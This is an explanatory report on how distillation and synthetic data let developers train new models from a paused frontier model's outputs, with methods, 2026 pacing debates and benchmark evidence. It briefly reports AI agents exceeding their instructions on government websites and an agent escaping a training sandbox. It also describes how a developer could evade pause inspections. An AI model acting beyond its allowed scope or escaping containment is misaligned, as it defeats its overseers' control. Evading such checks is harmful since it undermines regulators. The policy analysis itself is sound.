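# Distillation and synthetic-data training from a paused frontier model

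## A paused frontier model and the models trained on its outputs

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers have long used it to make small, cheap models that behave much like large ones. It matters for AI policy because it may leave a gap in a pause on training the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. When a developer or a government pauses that training, existing models normally stay in use, and developers can train other models on their outputs. Here, a "paused model" is a frontier model whose further training has stopped under a pause, but whose weights still exist and can still produce outputs.

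### How developers build a model and run it

A language model consists of many billions of numbers, called weights, that together turn a stretch of text into a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, they run the model over trillions of tokens of text and code, and at each position a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. In post-training, they then show the model examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which they have the model attempt tasks repeatedly, score the attempts and adjust the weights to favor whatever scored well. The model's general command of language and facts comes mostly from pre-training, while post-training turns it into a system that follows instructions, works through a proof or operates a computer.

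Inference means running a model after its weights are set. A user supplies text and the model continues it, token by token. Training and inference both use floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that developers and regulators count to measure the size of a run. But inference does not change the weights, so the same file can serve a million customers for years after training ends, in as many copies as the available chips can run.

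Training and inference overlap in practice, since reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. The model has to write its attempts before anyone can score them. Anyone drafting a rule against "training" therefore has to decide how to treat text that a model produces for use in training.

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Suppose a developer wants a student that repairs faulty computer programs. The developer gives the teacher several thousand broken programs, has it write a diagnosis and a repair for each, runs the repaired programs, and discards the ones that still fail. The student then trains on the remaining solutions as it would on any other text, by raising the probability of each next token. A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities as well as its text can instead train the student to match the whole list of probabilities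 at each position. This gives the student more information from every token, because the list also includes the continuations that the teacher rated as nearly as likely.

Synthetic data is the broader term, covering training text, code or worked solutions that a model wrote, rewrote or filtered. The repaired programs in the example are synthetic data, and training a student on them is distillation. Web pages that a model selects for quality are also synthetic data in this broad sense, even though people wrote them and a student trained on them reproduces nothing the teacher wrote.

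Developers pay for such data because good substitutes are rare. People seldom write down every step they took to find a bug or a proof, and even more rarely do so in large volumes and a consistent format. The data also saves the cost of search. A teacher that learned a method through reinforcement learning may have failed a very large number of times first. The student trains directly on the successful method, so its developer does not pay for those failures again. This is the main reason a student can cost so much less to train than its teacher did. How much of the teacher's ability transfers varies with the task and has to be measured.

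### What a pause can stop

The word "pause" covers rules with quite different objects, and distillation fares differently under each.

A pause may forbid training runs above a compute threshold, measured in FLOP. This is practical because the developer knows roughly how large a run will be before it begins, an inspector can estimate its size from the number of chips and the days they were busy, and nobody has to agree on what the model can do. But the threshold applies only to training runs, so it doesn't restrict the use of a model that has already been trained. The developer may keep the weights on its servers, sell access to the model, use it in house, and have it write training data continuously. Runs below the threshold also remain lawful. A developer can therefore generate as much teacher output as it can afford and train a student on it, provided the student's own run stays under the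 threshold.

A pause may instead forbid any gain in capability, however a developer achieves it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covers an early popular version, the 2025 open letter for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which received about 50,000 signatures. Its signatories based the limit on what a system can do and didn't mention the size of a training run. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers a more detailed version in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The simplest option it proposes is a temporary, mandatory halt to improvements in frontier capabilities, including those of models that a company uses only internally.

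On its face, a halt of this sort covers distillation, because it limits a model's abilities, whatever the size of its training run. But it is unclear whether a student that only matches the paused model counts as a "gain", since it doesn't advance the frontier but does add a second model at that level, perhaps in different hands. Enforcement is also difficult. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the government could require companies to use all their compute on inference for outside customers, which would leave the developer no chips for updating a student. However, the paused model would then be answering questions at full capacity, and any customer with its own chips could store the answers and train on them. Lifland and colleagues present the measure as a stopgap, so this loophole may be tolerable.

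A pause may allow training to continue but stop a model's release or use. Stopping release prevents outsiders from accessing the teacher model, but the developer still has access. The developer is also best placed to distill the model, because it has the full weights and isn't bound by customer limits.

A stop on internal use would restrict distillation further. One option from Lifland and colleagues is to make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model's training ends before using it for AI research. If generating training data counts as AI research, as it seems it should, the developer would have to wait that long before using the model to train others. Stopping all inference would prevent the model from generating new training data for as long as the stop lasted, but a developer that had already stored a few billion tokens of the model's answers could still train on those.

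So the size of a run, which is the easiest of these things to regulate, is also the one that leaves distillation most room.

### The debate on pacing in 2026

This was mostly hypothetical until 2026, when developers began to halt their own training runs. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so first in July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. The company gave a second reason for caution in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

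At the end of July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures by one count and more than 1,200 according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), written a day after publication. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They worry that if AI systems take over AI research, capabilities may grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone.

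They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing the frontier, so that a slowdown is possible if it is ever needed. They do not ask for the slowdown itself. Lifland and colleagues, writing a week later, define "pacing" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. They add in passing that a slower American frontier would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distill from. By that definition, a pause is the extreme case of pacing, and a student model that reaches the specified level early defeats the purpose just as a large new model would.

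In September OpenAI stopped training its latest models for the second time in three months. Condon reports that the company said it would resume only when confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. According to Condon, the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Later reporting cites an agent's escape from a training sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. In both accounts, the concern was the models' behavior rather than the number of FLOP used in training.

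According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool-using inference for its newest generation of models, while ChatGPT and the API for outside developers kept running. If so, both older and newer models could still have served as teachers during the pause. The older models were still answering the public, and the newest could apparently still produce text without tools, which is enough to write out a worked solution. The report is not evidence that OpenAI trained anything on those outputs.

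In the same month, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), dated 30 November, he still rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in the companies, and set speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

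Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the policy but not with the strategy behind it. Anthropic hopes to pull rivals towards safer practice by leading the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race by racing to lead, and that its best practice is still far from adequate.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman favour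 perplexity as the measure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had proposed using perplexity a week earlier.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had to pick among eight equally likely ones. A perplexity limit would apply to any finished model however its developer trained it, including a student trained on a paused model's outputs. But the limit could miss a student's gains, because a student may become much better at solving problems without becoming much better at predicting ordinary text.

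Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman leave open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would follow from a breach. The law offers little help, so whoever drafts the first binding pause rule will have few settled definitions to copy. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes American legislation as largely stalled, with some chance of progress once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

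### A stopped run and a new model

Suppose a government forbids any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP because agents built on the newest models keep breaking out of their test environments. When the rule takes effect, one developer's largest run has already passed the limit, so the developer stops it that day and stores the weights. Over the next two months, the developer has the stopped model answer two million problems in mathematics, programming and biology, keeps the answers that pass an automatic check, and trains a new model on them. The new run takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, one hundredth of the limit. Afterward, the new model solves most of the problems that previously only the stopped model could solve.

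The developer has declared both training runs and stopped the one that was too large. The new run is of ordinary size, but its data comes from the stopped model, which has been running continuously since the pause. An inspector would discover this only by asking where the data came from. The rule as worded does not cover the source of the data, so the developer may continue. It now has a second model with most of the first's abilities and possibly the same tendency to break out, and nothing in the rule prevents it from training a third.

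## Identify how the teacher's outputs reach the student

The developer in that example trained a new model on the paused model's saved written answers. It could also have trained the new model to match the paused model's token probabilities, used the paused model to score the new model's attempts or to rewrite pre-training text in bulk, or trained a copy of the paused model to behave without a hint as the original does with one. These methods require different kinds of access to the paused model, so different people could still use each one during a pause. They also leave different records for an inspector.

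### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Before a language model picks a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, which makes the differences among unlikely tokens easier to learn from. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to match a larger one's probabilities, using the same raised temperature for both.

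Suppose a text begins "The patient's temperature was" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 5 | 0.876 | 0.690 |
| elevated | 3 | 0.118 | 0.254 |
| purple | 0 | 0.006 | 0.057 |

An untrained student gives each of the three tokens a probability of one third. If the text actually continues with "high", ordinary training raises "high" and lowers the other two equally, even though "elevated" is a near-synonym and "purple" is nonsense. Matching the teacher at T = 2 also raises "high", but it lowers "purple" about three and a half times as much as "elevated".

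Developers usually combine the two signals in one loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

L = α · CE + (1 − α) · T² · KL(p ‖ q)

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives the actual next token at T = 1. KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p<sub>i</sub> log(p<sub>i</sub> / q<sub>i</sub>), where q is the student's distribution and both p and q use the raised temperature. It is zero when p and q match. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms, and the factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients at high temperature. The untrained student's cross-entropy is 1.10 and its divergence at T = 2 is 0.33, so with α = 0.1 the loss is 0.11 + 1.19 = 1.30. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy too, which differs from the divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student. They generally got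 the best results with a low weight on the true label.

The teacher's probabilities can carry information about things the student never sees. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the handwritten digits used to train a student. After they corrected the student's bias against answering 3, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. A student may therefore learn about a dangerous subject even if the developer keeps that subject out of the transfer data.

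This method needs the teacher's probabilities, or the logits or internal states from which to compute them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that commercial APIs don't expose enough for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that a company distilling its own model can use the model's probabilities and hidden states, while unauthorized outsiders often have only its outputs. During a pause, the developer could therefore still use this method, as could anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips if the weights are public or stolen.

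The teacher has to process every passage on which the student is trained to match it, so the method leaves a record of heavy inference that produces little or no text. It may also leave very large files. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing the teacher's full output for a billion tokens of text would take 256 terabytes. Developers can store much less. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes keeping only the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position and combining the rest into one category. An inspector who looks only for huge probability files could miss these smaller ones.

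### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta used probability matching at very large scale to train Llama 4 Maverick. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Maverick for download and previewed a larger model, Behemoth, which Meta had "codistilled" into it. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters (weights), with 288 billion active for any one token, while Maverick had 400 billion, with 17 billion active.

During pre-training, Maverick learned from both hard targets (the actual next tokens) and soft targets (Behemoth's probabilities). Meta's loss changed the balance between them over the course of training, much like varying α in the formula above. For most of the training data, Meta amortized the compute needed to run Behemoth for the targets, apparently because Behemoth was already processing the same text for its own training. Meta ran Behemoth separately on any new material in Maverick's data.

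Meta credits distillation from Behemoth for both released models in its opening summary, but mentions only Maverick in its technical description. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later set of notes on the family, likewise lists Behemoth as a teacher for both and reports codistillation only for Maverick. Meta claimed "substantial quality improvements" but did not publish a comparison with a Maverick trained without Behemoth, so outsiders can't tell how much the teacher contributed.

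Behemoth was still training when Meta announced it, so it was not a paused model. Meta said at the time that it was not yet releasing Behemoth. One commentator's notes, *Llama 4*, say that Meta later dropped it for poor performance, but they are weak evidence of what happened. The case still shows that an unreleased model can shape one that anybody can download. A ban on releasing Behemoth would not have affected Maverick. If a pause had stopped Behemoth's training halfway through, Meta would still have had any targets it had stored by then.

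### Fine-tuning on written answers

A developer without the teacher's probabilities can train on its written answers, usually with the reasoning included, as in the earlier example of repaired programs. For a prompt x and the teacher's answer y, the loss is the ordinary one for next-token prediction:

L = −(1/N) Σ<sub>t</sub> log q(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub> … y<sub>t−1</sub>)

The teacher samples each token from its probability distribution, so a student trained on enough of the teacher's text moves toward the same distribution, as Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains.

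The developer can improve on the teacher's typical answer by sampling many answers and keeping the good ones, which is called rejection sampling. If the teacher solves a problem one time in ten, 32 independent attempts have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>32</sup>) of including at least one correct solution. The student then trains on correct solutions that the teacher rarely produces. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

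The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes in unusual detail how a teacher's outputs reached the student. To prepare its flagship models for reinforcement learning, the team first used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to discard problems that were hard to verify or that it could answer without reasoning. Another model, QwQ-32B, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem, and people checked the answers where it kept failing. For the other problems, the team removed solutions that were wrong, repetitive, apparently guessed, inconsistent with their own summary, mixed in language or style, or too similar to problems reserved for testing. The largest flagship has 235 billion parameters and QwQ-32B has about 32 billion, so the teacher was much smaller than the student. A pause rule that defines distillation as copying from a large model into a small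 one would not cover this case.

The main weakness of training on written answers is that the student learns only from situations the teacher gets into. Once the student makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue text unlike any it trained on, and its errors compound. Thinking Machines adds that a student can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

Text is also the easiest output to get, since any customer can collect it while the service runs. But outsiders get a poorer version, because companies usually hide a model's full reasoning from users, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

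The provider's request logs, if it keeps them, are the best evidence of how the teacher's outputs reached the student. The student's developer may have only a file of prompts and answers. Interconnects mentions a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens for Olmo 3, an open model. At about four bytes per token, that is 80 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Because the student can be trained from the saved file, the teacher can be switched off before training starts.

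### Scoring the student's own text

On-policy distillation deals with the compounding errors by having the student write the text. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, set out a general form of it, and the version from Thinking Machines has four steps:

1. The developer loads the teacher so that it can score text. Its weights stay fixed.
2. The student answers a batch of prompts, and a program records the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
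3. The teacher reads the answers and returns the probability that it would have given to each of the same tokens. It writes nothing itself.
4. The program gives every token the reward log p(y<sub>t</sub>) − log q(y<sub>t</sub>), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's, and updates the student to make high-reward tokens more likely. The student then writes new answers.

Averaged over the student's own text, the reward is minus the reverse KL divergence:

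KL(q ‖ p) = E<sub>y∼q</sub> [log q(y<sub>t</sub>) − log p(y<sub>t</sub>)]

Each probability depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens. In the three-token example, with T = 1, the untrained student would receive +0.97 for writing "high", −1.03 for "elevated" and −4.03 for "purple".

The forward divergence, KL(p ‖ q), is large when the student gives low probability to something the teacher would write, so minimizing it makes the student spread its probability over all the teacher's options, including some it can't carry out well. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), is large when the student writes something the teacher would not, so minimizing it makes the student concentrate on the teacher's more probable continuations and lose variety. Agarwal and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the task.

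Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward at the end of an attempt. If a student writes a 1,000-token solution and a program marks it wrong, the student gets at most one bit of information, which doesn't show which line was wrong. In distillation, the teacher returns 1,000 scores for the same solution, one for each token. Thinking Machines describes this difference as O(1) bits per attempt for reinforcement learning and O(N) for distillation, where N is the number of tokens.

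Its worked example is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a small student model solves as plain arithmetic. The teacher gives the largest penalties to the tokens that begin a wrong line of reasoning and almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the earlier tokens.

The student must already be fairly capable, because the teacher can't reward useful steps that the student never writes. Developers therefore commonly fine-tune the student on written answers first, as the Qwen team did for its smaller models. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the two models must have compatible patterns of reasoning and that the teacher must offer the student something new, which a higher test score alone doesn't guarantee. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly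 argues that a teacher can be too close to the student to add much or too far ahead for the student to follow, so the strongest paused model isn't necessarily the best teacher for a weak student.

In 2026 developers have used the method mainly to merge specialists. Reinforcement learning in one field tends to erode skills gained in another, so developers train separate copies of a model on mathematics, programming and other fields, then distill all the copies into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten such teachers and reports that on-policy distillation entirely replaced the previous model's mixed reinforcement-learning stage. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers. Each prompt goes to only one of them, so adding teachers doesn't add scoring work. *GLM-5* (2026) describes using versions of the same model from earlier training stages as teachers,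 to recover skills that later stages had damaged.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that the teachers in these reports are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model. A pause plainly forbids training new specialists from a paused model, because that is further training of the model. Merging specialists finished before the pause is harder to classify, since they stay fixed and only the student changes.

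The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Xiaomi, proposes a cycle in which the merged student undergoes more reinforcement learning to produce stronger specialists, which then teach the student. By default, the model's developers also add a reward for correct results to the teacher's scores, which gives the student a signal that doesn't depend on the teacher.

On-policy distillation needs less from the teacher than full probability matching does. *Motif 3* (2026) uses one number per token, the teacher's log-probability for the token the student wrote. An interface that returns only generated text can't provide that number for text the customer submits, so in most cases the method is limited to those who hold the teacher's weights and customers of a service that scores submitted text.

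It also needs the teacher throughout the student's training, because the student's answers keep changing. Unlike training on saved answers, it would end immediately if all inference on the paused model stopped.

The trace is a paused model that runs in step with another model's updates but generates no tokens, so a monitor that counts generated tokens would miss it. The code may not stand out either, because many reinforcement-learning programs already compare the student with a reference model to stop it drifting, and Thinking Machines notes that swapping in a different reference can be a one-line change. Storage and generation records are more useful. DeepSeek logs each generated token so that an interrupted job can resume, and it keeps its teachers' weights in central storage and loads them when needed. An inspector could use access records from such a store to see which teacher served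 which run, if the developer has kept them.

### Writing training text in bulk

Developers can also use a teacher's outputs in pre-training or in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training that adds concentrated material on subjects such as code or medicine. The developer has the teacher rewrite source documents, perhaps as explanations or exercises with solutions, then filters the results for errors and duplicates, mixes them with other text, and trains the student on the mixture with the usual next-token loss. The student's training program is the same as for pre-training on human text.

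According to Interconnects, most of what people now call distillation is fairly benign work in which a model uses many tokens to refine existing data into a smaller amount of good data. This can still take a lot of compute. The Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU hours on a supercomputer, plus cloud credits, to make synthetic data.

Sometimes the teacher writes problems for the student to solve. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes using this method to train a programming model. An agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the program's tests check whether it succeeded. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for the previous version. A teacher can also supply only grades. The Qwen team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score its models' answers against reference solutions during reinforcement learning. A student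 trained this way may never see a sentence the teacher wrote, so a pause rule limited to "text generated by the paused model" would still allow the grades.

All this requires only text access, but it takes so much text that the paused model's developer, which has its own idle chips, has a large advantage over a customer. Generating the text is the conspicuous step, and the text is hard to notice once it is mixed into the training corpus. For example, 20 billion tokens would be 0.06% of the more than 32 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4.

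Accidental exposure complicates the evidence further. DeepSeek filters mass-produced, machine-written pages out of its web data, which suggests that such pages are common. Any developer that trains on recent web pages has probably trained on some of a paused model's text, so nearly every developer would violate a rule against training on any of it.

### Training a model against itself with a hint

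Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes the common form. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, receives a problem x and a reference solution h. The student, the copy being trained, receives only x and writes an answer. The teacher then assigns each token of that answer the probability p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, h, y<sub>1</sub> … y<sub>t−1</sub>), while the student assigns it q(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub> … y<sub>t−1</sub>). Training reduces the divergence between the two distributions, so that the student learns to write without h roughly what it would have written with it.

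Cursor used a narrower version for Composer 2.5. If the model called a nonexistent tool once in a session of several hundred tool calls, the mistake would barely affect the final reward. So Cursor inserted a short reminder of the available tools just before the bad call and recomputed the model's probabilities, which now favored a valid tool. It then trained the model toward those probabilities for that one turn, while ordinary reinforcement learning continued over the whole session.

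The student has to be able to learn to do without the hint. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that hints specific to one problem may not carry over to others, and that the method can make reasoning models check and correct themselves less. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, argues that the more a hint presupposes the solution, the more likely the student is to memorize instead of learn. By that measure, the standard hint, a full worked solution, is a poor choice.

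Self-distillation changes the model itself, so the developer needs its weights. Self-distilling a paused model is therefore further training, and a pause on training that model should cover it without a special clause about distillation. It is hard to notice because the developer needs no outside teacher or purchased data, and the run can be small. LMSYS (2026), which documents open software for on-policy distillation, describes using a single machine with eight GPUs to train a 35-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly. The surest evidence is a changed weights file, which an inspector can detect by comparing the file with a fingerprint taken on the day the pause began. A developer that trains a copy and leaves the original alone would pass that check, so the inspector would also have to find the copy.

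## Estimate how much capability the student gains

Training a student on a paused model's outputs may add almost nothing to its capability, or it may bring the student level with the paused model. To tell which, an evaluator needs the student's scores before and after training and the teacher's score on the same test. It also helps to know what the same student would score if trained without a teacher, since a developer may still be free to do that training during a pause. Few papers report all four scores, but several papers together provide them for one family of students.

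### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek used it to generate about 800,000 samples, then fine-tuned six smaller open models on them for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes a control in which DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each.

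The table shows the percentage of problems each model solves in a single attempt, averaged over repeated attempts. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming-contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
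| Same 32B base, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The control still scored 25 points below the distilled student on AIME after more than five million attempts at problems. The student, which was trained only on R1's answers, scored within about seven points of R1.

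A better control than DeepSeek's was available. *DAPO* (2025) reports that an improved reinforcement-learning recipe reached 50% on AIME 2024 from the same base model, in half as many steps as DeepSeek's control, while a plain recipe reached 30%. The advantage of distillation therefore depends partly on the strength of the competing method, but even the improved recipe scored more than 22 points below the distilled student.

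Far fewer than 800,000 samples can also produce a large gain. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that training on 920 of R1's worked solutions raised the same base model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.8% to 61.2%. The DAPO model, trained by reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems, scored 50.6% in the same evaluation. The 920 problems came from past AIME exams, which may have inflated the student's score. But the student's lead was larger on AIME 2025, where it scored 50.0% and DAPO scored 32.9%.

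R1 generates about 8,800 tokens on an average competition problem, so 920 answers come to roughly eight million tokens. To prevent a gain of this kind, a pause rule that limited the volume of the teacher's output would have to set the limit well below that total.

### On-policy distillation against reinforcement learning

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on a teacher's outputs.

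| Further training | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | – | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 | 63.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6 | 61.3 |

Distillation produced the better model with a tenth of the GPU-hours, though its 1,800 hours exclude the teacher's training. The Qwen team also found that distilling into small models raised the share of problems they solved at least once in 64 attempts. This suggests the students learned solutions that had been almost out of their reach, rather than only becoming more consistent.

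Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the result with Qwen3-8B-Base. Fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with answers from QwQ-32B brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, then raised its score to 70%. By extrapolation, continued fine-tuning would have needed about two million prompts to reach the same score.

On-policy distillation used 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, student and teacher combined, to gain the extra ten points. By extrapolation, fine-tuning would require 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for the student alone, which is nine times as much, or about thirty times as much when the teacher's generation of the training data is included. These ratios are rough because nobody ran the two-million-prompt baseline, and because the FLOP count assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, whereas Thinking Machines used Qwen3-8B, which taught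 slightly better.

A second experiment isolates what reinforcement learning adds. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached its teacher's AIME score in fewer than ten steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. In a further test, a copy trained on 5,120 attempts at a single problem came close to the teacher's score.

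This matters for a pause because developers routinely save intermediate versions of a model. A developer that kept a version of the paused model from before its reinforcement learning already has a well-matched student, and might reproduce that stage with one or two percent of the original compute. The experiment covered only one small model and one subject, so the percentage is a rough order of magnitude at best.

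### A teacher already paid for

All these comparisons treat the teacher as free. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out what happens when it isn't. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, never from the actual next token. The measure was cross-entropy on held-out text, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. This formula predicted a student's cross-entropy to within about 1%:

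L<sub>S</sub> = L<sub>T</sub> + L<sub>T</sub><sup>−c₀</sup> · (1 + (L<sub>T</sub> / (d₁ L̃<sub>S</sub>))<sup>1/f₁</sup>)<sup>−c₁f₁</sup> · (A / N<sub>S</sub><sup>α</sup> + B / D<sub>S</sub><sup>β</sup>)<sup>γ</sup>

L<sub>S</sub> and L<sub>T</sub> are the cross-entropies of the student and teacher, N<sub>S</sub> is the student's parameter count, and D<sub>S</sub> is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃<sub>S</sub> is the cross-entropy the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are fitted constants. Everything after the first L<sub>T</sub> measures how far the student falls short of imitating its teacher, and the last bracket shrinks as the student's parameter count or number of training tokens increases. The teacher's size and training data affect L<sub>S</sub> only through L<sub>T</sub>.

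The cost of the whole exercise is approximately

FLOP ≈ 3F(N<sub>S</sub>)D<sub>S</sub> + a · F(N<sub>T</sub>)D<sub>S</sub> + b · 3F(N<sub>T</sub>)D<sub>T</sub>

where F(N) is the FLOP that a model with N parameters needs to process one token, and N<sub>T</sub> and D<sub>T</sub> are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The three terms are the student's training, the teacher's work of producing probabilities, and the teacher's own training. Setting a or b to zero leaves that term out of the bill.

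With b = 1, ordinary training of the student always gives a lower cross-entropy than distillation for the same total compute, so a developer that wants one good student should skip the teacher. With b = 0, distillation gives the lower cross-entropy up to a certain amount of compute, after which ordinary training catches up. That amount is larger for larger students. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is worthwhile when a teacher already exists or has other uses.

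A paused model meets both conditions. Its developer spent the training compute before the pause and may still be earning money from the model, so b = 0. If the developer also stored the teacher's probabilities before the pause, a = 0 as well, which is the most favorable case. A compute threshold also favors distillation because it keeps the student's training run small, and for a student of a given size, distillation has its advantage at small budgets. A pause of this type therefore makes distillation more attractive than it was before.

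How far the advantage extends at frontier scale is uncertain. The largest model in these experiments is far smaller than a frontier model, and predicting English web pages is only loosely related to tasks like finding software flaws. The number of FLOP at which a paused teacher stops being useful also depends on the student's size.

### Strong teachers and small students

The formula also implies that a better teacher can produce a worse student. As the teacher improves, L<sub>T</sub> falls, but the factors that multiply the last bracket rise because a better teacher is harder to imitate. If the student is weak enough, the second effect eventually outweighs the first. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues argue that the gap is in learning ability, which depends only partly on size.

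A stronger teacher can add little to the student's gain. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student by ordinary on-policy distillation and averaged its scores on six mathematics tests. A 4-billion-parameter teacher that scored 62.0% raised the student from 25.0% to 42.9%. A 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 73.8% raised it to 43.2%, only 0.3 points higher.

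*Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the gap to strong teachers' many-step reasoning, which a small student cannot absorb. The usual remedy is to start with a weak teacher and move to stronger ones as the student improves. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) instead attributes the gap to separate pre-training, which makes a large teacher tend to produce continuations that the student would hardly ever write.

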